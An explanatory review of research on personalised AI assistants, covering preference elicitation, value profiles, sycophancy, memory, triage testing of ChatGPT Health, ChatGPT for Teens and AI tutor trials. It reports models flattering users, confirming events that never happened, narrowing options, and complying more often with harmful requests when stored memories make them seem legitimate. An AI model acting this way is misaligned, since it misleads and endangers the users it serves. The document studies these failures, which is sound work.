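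Alberts and colleagues fixed most of this by telling the models to consider the user's personal risks, sensitivities and constraints. In a scenario with two enthusiastic companions, six of the models had a pass rate of 94.6% with this instruction, compared with 51.5% when told only to be helpful and harmless. These models are now old, and the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, was also the highest-scoring model, so the exact figures have little current value. But the size of the improvement is a good reason to test a finished product with its standing instructions, not only the underlying model.

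### Asking the user, and fitting the answer to the reply

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models could find out what a user wanted by asking. It used ten existing sets of questions in subjects such as maths, science, medicine and social reasoning. Language models generated 100 personas and gave them preferences that depended on the question, such as for plain language, analogies or reassurance. A simulated user then answered the tested model's questions truthfully for up to five turns, but volunteered nothing.

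To score an answer, a model judge rated how well it met each relevant preference, up to a maximum of 5. The overall fit was the weighted average

fit = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …

where g is the rating for a preference, w is its importance to this user, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a student cares mostly about plain words (0.7) and somewhat about seeing every step (0.3). An answer that gets 4 for plain words and 2 for steps has a fit of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4.

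Each model answered with no information about the user (fit B), after asking questions (fit D), and with the full list of preferences (fit O). Li and colleagues reported 100 × (D − B)/(O − B), the percentage of the gap between the generic answer and the fully informed one that the model closed by asking questions. If B is 3.0 and O is 4.0, the student's 3.4 gives a score of 40. A fit of 2.8 would give −20, meaning the generic answer would have suited the student better.

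Of the 210 combinations of a model and a question set, 61 (29.0%) had negative scores. Each score is an average over many conversations, so the share of individual conversations in which asking made things worse may be different. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, ten of the 21 models did worse when they asked questions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, five did, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 35.7. One likely reason for the low scores is that the models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, although they had five turns. Models that asked more questions tended to give answers that fit the user better.

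Personalisation also made the models less accurate. They got 65.2% of the questions right with no information about the user, 61.8% with the full list of preferences and 60.1% after asking the user questions. Accuracy fell most in maths but improved on some everyday reasoning. For a tutor, wrong answers may be a bigger problem than explanations that don't suit the student, since a student who likes the explanation has less reason to doubt the answer. Facts about who the user is can also affect accuracy. *TriAlign* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which the same model answered 62% of factual questions correctly for Obama supporters and 54% for Trump supporters.

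PrefDisco has a rather weak foundation, because language models also decided which preferences were relevant to which question. When three people checked a sample of those decisions, the models matched the majority view 61.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. The preferences also cover only how to explain something, not what the user is trying to achieve. A high score would show that the girl got the kind of explanation she likes, but not whether she learned from it.

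Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to fit answers to what people care about. Their profiles came from a representative sample of 959 Americans who filled in a 57-item questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as achievement, security and care for others. The researchers picked 152 profiles that were as different as possible and had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. For example, a person might have to choose between accepting a promotion and moving closer to a sick parent.

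They suspected that a full profile would contain too much irrelevant information. So they multiplied each value's importance to the user, relative to that user's average, by its relevance to the scenario (0, 0.5 or 1). They then gave the model the two values with the highest products. Suppose the man with the dizzy spells scores 1.5 for tradition, 1.2 for independence and 0.8 for security, and asks whether to give up driving. Tradition is irrelevant to this question, so its product is 1.5 × 0 = 0. They would give the model independence (1.2) and security (0.8), although tradition is what he values most.

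To measure success, they compared the order of the user's values with the order of the values that a judge found in the reply. On this measure 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored as follows:

| What the model received | Match with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| The full value profile | 0.292 |
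| The relevant values only | 0.372 |
| The relevant values, plus extra training for each value | 0.522 |

Demographic facts were almost useless, and a short, relevant selection worked better than the full profile. The four methods that needed no extra training ranked in the same order on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a different and larger model. Irrelevant detail might cause the same problem for an assistant that can search years of medical records, although the study did not test records.

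However, the judge's rating of the replies' logic fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5 with the extra training. Human readers saw a smaller fall. In a separate check, 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed the chosen values on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave 4.44 to ordinary replies and 4.62 to replies that used the relevant values, a difference many users might not notice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose to measure whether advice matched a person's values, not whether it left the person better off.

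### When personal information makes answers worse

Knowing more about a user can make a model too agreeable. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models for this at Meta. They counted only inappropriate agreement, in which the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or qualified. They wrote 3,298 messages to invite such agreement through tactics like flattery and emotional pressure.

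Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Personal conversation before the message also raised it, even if the conversation had been with somebody else. A long analytical text with nothing personal in it slightly lowered the rate, so prompt length alone can't explain the increase. The models may be responding partly to the personal tone of a conversation. Every message was meant to get the model to agree, so the increase could be quite different in ordinary use.

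Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested a common explanation for sycophancy, that people reward flattery when they rate answers. In three collections of human choices, people preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and was often largest where agreement was justified. This weakens the idea that human ratings in general make models sycophantic. It doesn't rule out OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update, because that account concerned one specific training signal.

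In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at sycophancy and two other side effects. One is irrelevant personalisation, such as bringing a user's illness into an arithmetic problem. The other is narrowing, where the model leaves out useful options because of who the user is. They gave 13 models the same questions with no personal information, with a profile, with memories of past conversations, and with both. On average, personal information worsened scores by 45.9% for irrelevant personalisation, 41.7% for narrowing and 61.7% for sycophancy.

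These percentages depend on the benchmark's own scales, so they shouldn't be compared with Meta's 6.97 points. The judge also measured sycophancy partly by how far a reply moved towards the user's preferences, so it may have counted some welcome adaptation as a fault. The narrowing is still a concern because users can't easily detect it. If a patient's profile shows that he is short of money and the assistant never mentions physiotherapy, he has no way to know that he missed an option he might have found the money for.

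Memory also gives an assistant more opportunities to be sycophantic by agreeing with a user's false account of the past. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that remember past conversations, includes cases in which the user refers to something that never happened. Suppose the man with the dizzy spells writes that the assistant told him in May he could skip his tablets when he felt faint. The assistant should tell him that it has no record of this rather than confirm it.

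Remembering harmless facts about a user can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, built a benchmark called PS-Bench that gives assistants memories of a user's routines, hobbies and work, then sends them harmful requests from existing safety tests. They tested five models with five memory systems each, and in all 25 combinations the assistant complied more often than the same model did without memory. The relative increases ranged from 15.8% to 243.7%, and in the worst case the rate of harmful replies rose from 9.0% to 30.9%.

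The effect was strongest when the memories were about the same subject as the request. Guo and colleagues think the memories suggest an innocent reason for the user to make a request that the model would normally refuse. They reduced the problem by adding a step in which the assistant checks whether personal context is making a harmful request look legitimate. For health assistants, a user's history of depression or illness can make a dangerous question look like an ordinary medical one, but it is also a reason to take more care with the answer.

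### How far to trust the judges and the simulated users

Model judges produced most of the scores in these tests, and their agreement with people varies with the task. Meta's judge agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 replies, although the raters had co-written the paper and so knew what they were looking for. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's judge of logic agreed only weakly with human readers, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The readers agreed with one another even less, at 0.10, so the judge's low score doesn't necessarily mean that it judged poorly.

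Predicting what one particular person will like seems to be much harder. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes MyScholarQA, a research tool that infers a researcher's interests from papers they choose, suggests ways to tailor a report to the researcher and then writes the report. In the first tests, which used simulated users and model judges, the judges preferred its tailored suggestions to generic ones more than 91% of the time. In an early trial, five real users liked the two kinds about equally.

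Then 21 computer scientists brought their own papers and questions to 90-minute interviews and used the tool while thinking aloud. They were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints about the rest revealed nine common kinds of error that the earlier tests had missed. When writing profiles, the tool sometimes applied a point from one paper to all of a person's work. Some of its suggestions were so narrow that they would have excluded useful material, and some reports were too vague to be worth reading.

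Balepur and colleagues next tested whether judges could catch these errors when told what to look for. They gave four models a definition of each kind of error, some examples and the material the user had seen, and asked whether the user had been satisfied. None of the models did better than always guessing the more common answer. The researchers acknowledge that a different judge or better instructions might do more, but developers can't assume that an off-the-shelf judge will detect when a profile is wrong.

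A tutor could easily make the same kind of error. After one good evening on brackets, it might record that the girl has mastered algebra and stop checking. The computer scientists could explain what was wrong with their profiles, but a fourteen-year-old might not be able to, so interviews with students would probably miss some errors too. Researchers rarely conduct interviews, though. Balepur and colleagues looked at 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 conference on language technology, and only two included a study with real end users.

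Tests with simulated conversations also rely on the simulated person behaving like a real one. PrefDisco's simulated users answer every question truthfully and never volunteer a fact. Li and colleagues chose this behaviour to make the test demanding and the comparison between models fair, and they accept that real people may express their preferences in more complicated ways. A real patient might forget that he stopped his tablets or play down a symptom, which would make an assistant do worse than in the simulation. He might also mention the crucial fact before anyone asks, which would make the assistant do better.

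Researchers could find out which matters more by giving the same assistant to real and simulated patients with the same condition and comparing what each group disclosed. They would also need to record what the real patients decided to do, because people using a model can do worse than the model alone.

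## Outside testing of products already released

A finished product contains more than a language model. ChatGPT Health, for example, adds standing instructions, memory, connections to medical records and banners that offer help in a crisis. Outside testers can test these parts together by signing up as customers. They type in prepared cases, or open accounts for invented users, and record the replies. They don't need the company's permission, but they can't see its instructions to the model, hold the model version fixed or find out why a reply changed.

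### Sixty prepared cases for ChatGPT Health

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing how urgently it told people to seek care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, for a total of 60 cases. One version had only symptoms and history, while the other added findings such as lab results and vital signs.

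They then varied four details of each case: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether someone had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms, and whether something such as insurance or transport made it hard to get care. Using every combination of these details gave 16 versions of each of the 60 cases, so the team collected 960 replies, each in a new conversation.

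The product had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had independently set the correct level for each case, using clinical guidelines. Their agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Half of the cases had a single correct level, and in the rest the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

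The headline results come from the cases with a single correct triage level. ChatGPT Health under-triaged, or advised less urgent care than the case needed, in 33 of 64 emergency replies (51.6%), each time advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged, or advised more urgent care than needed, in 83 of the 128 replies to people who could safely have stayed at home (64.8%). Most of these 83 replies advised a scheduled appointment, which is one level too high, and none advised going to an emergency department. Digital Health incorrectly reported that these people were told to seek immediate care.

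The 64 emergency replies concerned only two patients. One was a 36-year-old with asthma who was still wheezing after using an inhaler four times. The other was a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four textbook emergencies. The supplement to Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper gives the number of under-triaged replies for each:

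| Emergency | With test results | Symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures, and without it the failure rate would be 16%. ChatGPT Health often identified the asthma patient's warning signs, such as slightly raised carbon dioxide, but then treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that it recognises classic emergencies but misses those where the danger depends on how the illness is likely to progress. This fits the results, but two illnesses are limited evidence for a general rule.

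### The friend's opinion, race and crisis banners

Some variations included a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious". In the cases with two acceptable levels, the advice shifted in 32 of 240 replies with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. The raw counts give an odds ratio of (32/208) ÷ (8/232), or about 4.5. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), from a statistical model that accounts for some cases being easier to shift than others.

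This figure covers shifts in either direction, and some of the remarks were false alarms rather than reassurance, so it doesn't show that a dismissive friend makes a missed emergency almost 12 times as likely. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 replies that shifted after a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In urgent and emergency cases with one correct level, under-triage was slightly less common with a remark (13.4%) than without (17.9%), but the difference could easily be chance.

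The results on race are much less certain. In the same urgent and emergency cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of replies and white patients in 14.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher. The rates were also 17.0% for women and 14.3% for men. The study did not find bias, but it was too small to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

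The crisis banner, which links to the American 988 suicide and crisis line, appeared inconsistently. In one scenario, a 27-year-old had suicidal thoughts and a specific method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also included normal blood test results, even though such results don't make a suicidal person safer. Across seven such scenarios, each with two versions, the banner appeared at least once in only 4 of the 14 versions.

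Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe the pattern as inverted, with the banner appearing less reliably for people at higher risk. That claim is weaker, because their counts show only a small difference: the banner appeared in 16 of 96 replies (17%) to people with a method in mind and 25 of 128 replies (20%) to the others, and almost all of the 25 came from one scenario. The inconsistency alone is worrying, since a person in crisis can't know which details will make the banner disappear.

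None of this tested connected medical records, the feature meant to personalize the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues typed every fact into the message and told ChatGPT Health to use only that information, so the study measured how it responds to a clear description of an illness without the user's records. Records could have helped the asthma patient if they showed an earlier stay in intensive care, or hurt him if they listed an inhaler he no longer used.

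### Whether the format caused the failures

According to Pulse Today, a British news site for GPs, OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it continuously updates the model. The study did differ from typical use, since few patients ask for a single letter from A to D, and the prompt required the product to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their cases were clear and complete, and that the product is unlikely to do better when real people leave things out. But real people can also answer the product's questions, which might help it do better.

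The journal's reviewers raised related concerns about Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper. In the peer review file, one pointed out that most of the variations hardly changed the advice, so the 960 replies were not really 960 separate tests. Another thought that people in a true emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. The researchers answered that the product is available at all hours and accepts questions about emergencies, and that OpenAI's own HealthBench includes emergency referrals.

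Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, put the complaint about format to the test. They gave the same 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six later models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They changed the wording of the question, the form of the answer, or both. When a model answered in prose, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each converted its main recommendation into one of the four levels, so both also judged their own answers. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the results were:

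| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation and confidence | 17% |
| Original | Prose | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

Prose answers scored lower, so these results don't support the idea that the letter format made ChatGPT Health look worse than it is. In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had found that natural messages improved the models' triage, using cases that language models had generated under a physician's direction. They withdrew that general claim after this larger test.

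But low scores for prose answers may not mean the advice was bad. Every prose answer that counted as under-triage still told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, usually the same day, and most gave conditions for going to hospital sooner. For ketoacidosis without test results, a typical reply told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to the emergency department if they were high or couldn't be checked. That advice is reasonable if the patient reads to the end and follows it, but a test that stops after one message can't show whether the patient would.

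The asthma case is also open to dispute. Three physicians using guidelines decided that it required an emergency department, but a physician who worked with Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed. If that physician is right, most of the 52% would not count as failures. The ketoacidosis failures are harder to excuse. In January, ChatGPT Health had the blood results and still advised waiting in 5 of 16 replies. All six later models sent that patient to the emergency department every time, in every format.

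This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the product has improved. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models directly because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. Their 17% also can't be compared with the original 52%, which pools all 16 variations. ChatGPT Health had made one mistake in four on the basic version of the four emergency cases. OpenAI has reported progress on its own tests. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) describes OpenAI's June claim that its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, performed about as well on health questions as its most advanced models. An outside team would still need to repeat the January cases on the current product to find out whether the mistakes remain.

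### Invented teenagers on ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested another OpenAI product, ChatGPT for Teens, with invented users. OpenAI announced the product, a set of settings and filters, on 18 August 2026 and turns it on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The nonprofit's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published its assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), on 7 October and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

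The teen settings reduce sensitive content and may remind a teenager to take a break. Study mode gives hints and questions instead of answers. A parent who links an account can schedule Study Hours, when new chats start in Study mode, and Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down. Linked parents can also receive alerts about suicide, self-harm, violence and, since 10 September, eating disorders.

The testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. Each message counted as one prompt, and many were part of longer conversations. Before the launch, the testers used paid accounts for a 13-year-old linked to a parent and a 17-year-old without a linked parent. Afterwards they added free accounts and other ages. They mostly kept the default settings, with memory on.

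The testers used each of two accounts to ask ChatGPT 40 times to complete a homework assignment, either a set of problems on Pythagoras's theorem or some history writing. With Study mode off, ChatGPT reminded the student about Study mode in 91% of runs and then did the work in all 80 runs. Before the launch, it had done the work in about 80% of runs. With Study mode on, it usually taught the student but often offered a "Show me the answer" button. During Study Hours, a teenager could also delete the tag "@study" from a message and get the finished assignment.

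The girl with twelve bracket problems could therefore get around her parents' setting in a second or two. OpenAI's help page accurately describes Study Hours as a choice of how new chats start. A default like this might still help a student who half wants to learn, but it won't do much for a tired student at ten at night. The test can't show how many students would delete the tag.

For mental health, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers sent them from 13-year-olds' accounts before and after the launch:

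| What the reply contained | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A hotline, professional or general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies on suicide and self-harm that named a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. No reply on eating disorders named a hotline in either period, but the share that included some resource rose from 78% to 83%. The Institute requires 95% on its most serious harms, and ChatGPT scored below that for suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and psychosis and mania.

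The replies were often good. ChatGPT generally didn't give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. In one eating-disorder conversation, it refused to name a minimum number of calories, recognised signs of physical danger and repeatedly told the teenager to tell her mother and see a doctor. That is close to what the girl who hadn't eaten since yesterday would need. But only 13% of replies to the crisis prompts after the launch contained a question, compared with almost all before it, and without a question ChatGPT can't find out why she hasn't eaten.

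The settings also adapted very little to the individual. The testers found no meaningful difference between replies to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Using accounts registered to 19-year-olds, they sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on topics such as middle school and locker combinations. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but never switched the account to the teen settings. OpenAI's policy is to treat users as under 18 when their age is uncertain, but this doesn't protect a child whose age the software never classifies as uncertain.

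### Late alerts and OpenAI's reply

No parent received an alert when the testers explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

Older accounts produced four alerts in all. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts over several weeks from one 13-year-old's account, and 541 of them warranted a crisis resource. That account produced two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, and 251 of them were serious. That account also produced two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the subject. Neither of these later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and neither was repeated when the crisis talk continued.

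The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on weeks of worrying history, not on how serious a single message is. After reviewing a draft, OpenAI offered another explanation, that alerts can work only once the parent and teen accounts have been linked for about three hours. The company then added this to its help page. The Institute checked its new accounts, found that some had been linked for less than three hours and some for longer, and stood by its conclusion.

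It should have reported the two groups separately. The accounts that produced alerts had a longer history and had presumably been linked for longer, so the comparison can't show which mattered. The failures on accounts linked for more than three hours count against OpenAI's explanation, but how strongly depends on how many there were. Even if the three-hour delay explains most of the missing alerts, parents had no way to know about it, and a parent may well link the accounts on the same evening they become worried.

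OpenAI also disputed the assessment as a whole, saying that the testing did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). That objection has some force for the alerts but little for Study Hours, where the testers used the product exactly as a teenager could.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) acknowledges limits that raise further doubts about its comparison before and after the launch. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the fall in hotline referrals might have nothing to do with the teen settings. The Institute also didn't measure how far its scorers agreed. Its overall rating is a judgement about how severe and how likely each harm is, not an average of scores. The report also discloses funding from industry, including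 makers of some of the products the Institute evaluates, and says that the Institute keeps full editorial control.

### From a failure to a rate of harm

A single well-documented failure can show that a product doesn't do what its developer promised. If a teenager can delete a tag and get the answers, Study Hours don't enforce a parent's rule, even if teenagers rarely do it. If ChatGPT Health advises someone with ketoacidosis to wait, it can't be relied on to catch ketoacidosis. Better laboratory results don't rebut such a failure, because it happened in the product people use. Passing a test is weaker evidence, since ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual roleplay prompt in the Institute's set, but a determined teenager may think of others.

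Neither test measures the rate of harm among real users, because the testers chose the cases. Suppose ChatGPT Health under-triages 88% of asthma emergencies, 16% of ketoacidosis emergencies and none of the classic emergencies, as in January. If 100 people with emergencies included 10 with asthma, 10 with ketoacidosis and 80 with classic emergencies, it would under-triage about 10 of them. The same product would under-triage about 56 if the group included 60 with asthma, 20 with ketoacidosis and 20 with classic emergencies. The 52% in the headline also depends on the mix of cases, since half of the original emergency replies were about asthma.

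Harm also requires the person to follow the advice and to be worse off for it. Someone who can hardly breathe may go to hospital whatever a chatbot recommends, and a teenager who gets no hotline number may already be talking to a school counsellor. The harm may also be greater than the test suggests if real patients describe their symptoms badly. To find out how much harm occurs, researchers would need to know what real users ask and what they do next.

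These results also go out of date quickly. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a version that ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, and published six weeks later. OpenAI had changed how Health used records by the time it opened the product to all American adults in July. The teen assessment appeared nine days after testing ended, but OpenAI had launched one of the alerts during testing. An old failure is still worth retesting, particularly when it is as easy to check as a deleted tag.

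Ramaswamy and colleagues made retesting much easier by publishing all their cases and replies, which allowed Fraile Navarro and colleagues to rerun the cases within months. But a developer can train its next model on published cases, and that model may then pass without being safer in general, so testers should keep some cases private. To test personalisation in a health product, testers would also need accounts with medical records attached. OpenAI could supply invented records, including some with out-of-date medication lists.

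## Classroom trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials can show whether students learn more with an AI tutor than with an alternative such as a written hint or a human teacher. The most useful measure is unassisted performance, meaning how well a student does on a test without the AI, because a student using a chatbot can get every answer right without understanding any of them.

Studies of this kind were rare until recently. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's review *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), updated in November, covers 52 papers that can support causal claims, up from 20 in its March edition. Their results depend heavily on what the comparison students received, because an AI tutor can easily beat a written hint and still do no better than a teacher.

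### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of GPT-4 as a maths tutor in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at one large high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes the three groups. One practised with GPT Base, a chat window much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave students hints instead of the answer. The control group had no AI and used ordinary resources such as the textbook. All three then took a test without AI.

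KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results compared with the control group:

| Group | Practice problems solved | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

The 17% is a share of the control group's score, so if the control group had averaged 60 out of 100, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues think students used plain GPT-4 as a "crutch" while practising and so did worse on their own.

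Practice scores were a poor measure of learning. The GPT Tutor group solved more than twice as many practice problems as the control group but did no better on the test. A company that judged its tutor by practice scores would have considered both versions successful.

The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed the harm but didn't produce a gain. Because they applied to every student, the trial is good evidence for general limits, such as holding back the answer, but it doesn't show whether a tutor can fit its help to one student. It involved one school and a model that is now three years old. A newer model might give better hints, but it would also be better at doing the homework for students.

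A similar pattern has appeared in ordinary use. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* discusses a Chinese study in which AI users' homework scores rose while their exam scores fell. About 80% of the users combined very short homework times with high marks, which suggests that the AI was doing the work, and the exam losses were concentrated among them. Users who spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little. But the study did not randomly assign students to use AI, so some may have started using it because of trouble at home, such as a parent's absence, that would have lowered their exam scores anyway.

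A tutor that a university builds into its own courses can also harm students. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (SD). Students' activity in the course's online learning system fell by 0.90 SD. The estimated drop in grades was larger for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

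*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts that result with another study by the same researcher, which found tentative signs that a little AI-powered maths practice might help struggling middle schoolers. The two studies differed in both the tutor and the students, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

### What human tutors changed

The most informative trial about fitting a tutor to a child is fairly small. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports on 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. Eedi is an online maths platform whose multiple-choice questions link each wrong answer to a misconception. LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching, and the trial used a version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

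The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive a written hint whenever they got the first question on a topic wrong. The other 74 got a chat with a tutor instead. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The supervisor read every message LearnLM drafted and could send, edit or replace it. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

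| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question on that topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row comes closest to measuring unassisted performance, because students answered that question before getting any new help. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The interval includes zero, so the two may have been equally good, though the researchers put the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6%. The outcome was also a single multiple-choice question, which a student had a one in four chance of guessing correctly.

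A qualified teacher checked every message from LearnLM before a child saw it. FutureEd's *Research Notes* therefore overstates the results when it says they suggest that AI can work as a reliable teaching tool "on its own". LearnLM also appeared in the chat under a human name. The students knew from the consent process that their tutors might use AI, but they couldn't tell when, and they may have tried harder for someone they believed was a person.

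The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no change or a change of one or two characters, usually to an emoji. A later review found nothing harmful in the drafts and only five factual errors. The tutors may have approved some drafts too readily, since they could be helping several students at once. In a survey after the trial, 82.4% of the tutors chose this as the system's most useful feature.

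Tutors edited or rewrote 926 of LearnLM's drafts, and 44.3% of those edits changed the pacing of the conversation. These were about 410 messages, or one in nine of all drafts. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor described it asking about the reasons for a correct answer when the child's attitude was "I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Another found that students became frustrated and lost all interest in the question, so she overrode the draft.

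Another 19.5% of the edits, about 180 messages, changed the tone or persona. Tutors added personal touches and removed emojis they thought students would find fake. When one tutor saw a student she had helped before, she liked to say, "Oh Sarah, it's you again." LearnLM couldn't do that because its prompt contained nothing about earlier sessions.

LearnLM's prompt included the question, the student's wrong answer, the misconception behind it, the student's year group and a predicted quiz score. If the predicted score was below 50%, LearnLM was to use brief, simple language, and if it was 80% or more, it was to help with more advanced ideas. The platform had therefore personalised LearnLM to what the student probably knew, and the human tutors mostly had to adjust it to how the student was feeling and how much more she would put up with.

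The edits are direct evidence about whether the AI's messages fit individual students. An experienced teacher who was responsible for the student saw what the AI was about to send, knew how the conversation was going, and changed the message if it was wrong for that student. In most tests with written profiles, by contrast, the user is invented and a language model judges the answer. Many of the edited messages were mathematically sound. Asking a student to explain a correct answer is usually good teaching, but it can be wrong for a particular thirteen-year-old who wants to move on.

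The researchers inferred the reasons for the tutors' edits afterwards, so a tutor's actual reason could have been different. Gemini 2.5 Pro first sorted the edits by reason, then two researchers refined the categories and two expert tutors checked the results.

Nobody tested whether the tutors' edits to LearnLM's drafts helped students. A tutor who lets an impatient student go may keep him interested in maths, or may miss a chance to find out that he guessed. LearnLM was instructed to let students leave if they asked, but it was also allowed to probe a correct answer in case it was a guess. Researchers could test the effect of such edits by sending the original draft in a random half of the cases where a tutor wanted to change only the pacing, then comparing how the students did on the next topic.

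Google and Eedi ran the trial themselves, and both have an interest in the result. Eedi's research funders include the Walton Family Foundation, Schmidt Futures and the Rockefeller Foundation.

AI can also help human tutors rather than teach students directly. Tutor CoPilot, for example, offers tutors three possible replies to choose from. FutureEd describes a spring 2024 trial of the tool with 1,000 American elementary school students. Students whose tutors had it were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was as large as nine points among those with less experienced or lower-rated tutors. Much of the benefit seems to have come from helping weaker tutors teach more like good ones.

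*AI tutoring falls short of teachers in helping students master hard problems* (China Science Daily, 2026) reports on a University of Cambridge study at an English sixth-form college. AI tutoring may have helped students keep trying at difficult maths, but human teachers were better at helping them master the problems and at easing their stress. Test scores don't measure stress, though it may affect whether a student chooses maths again the following year.

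### A teacher-led trial in Sierra Leone

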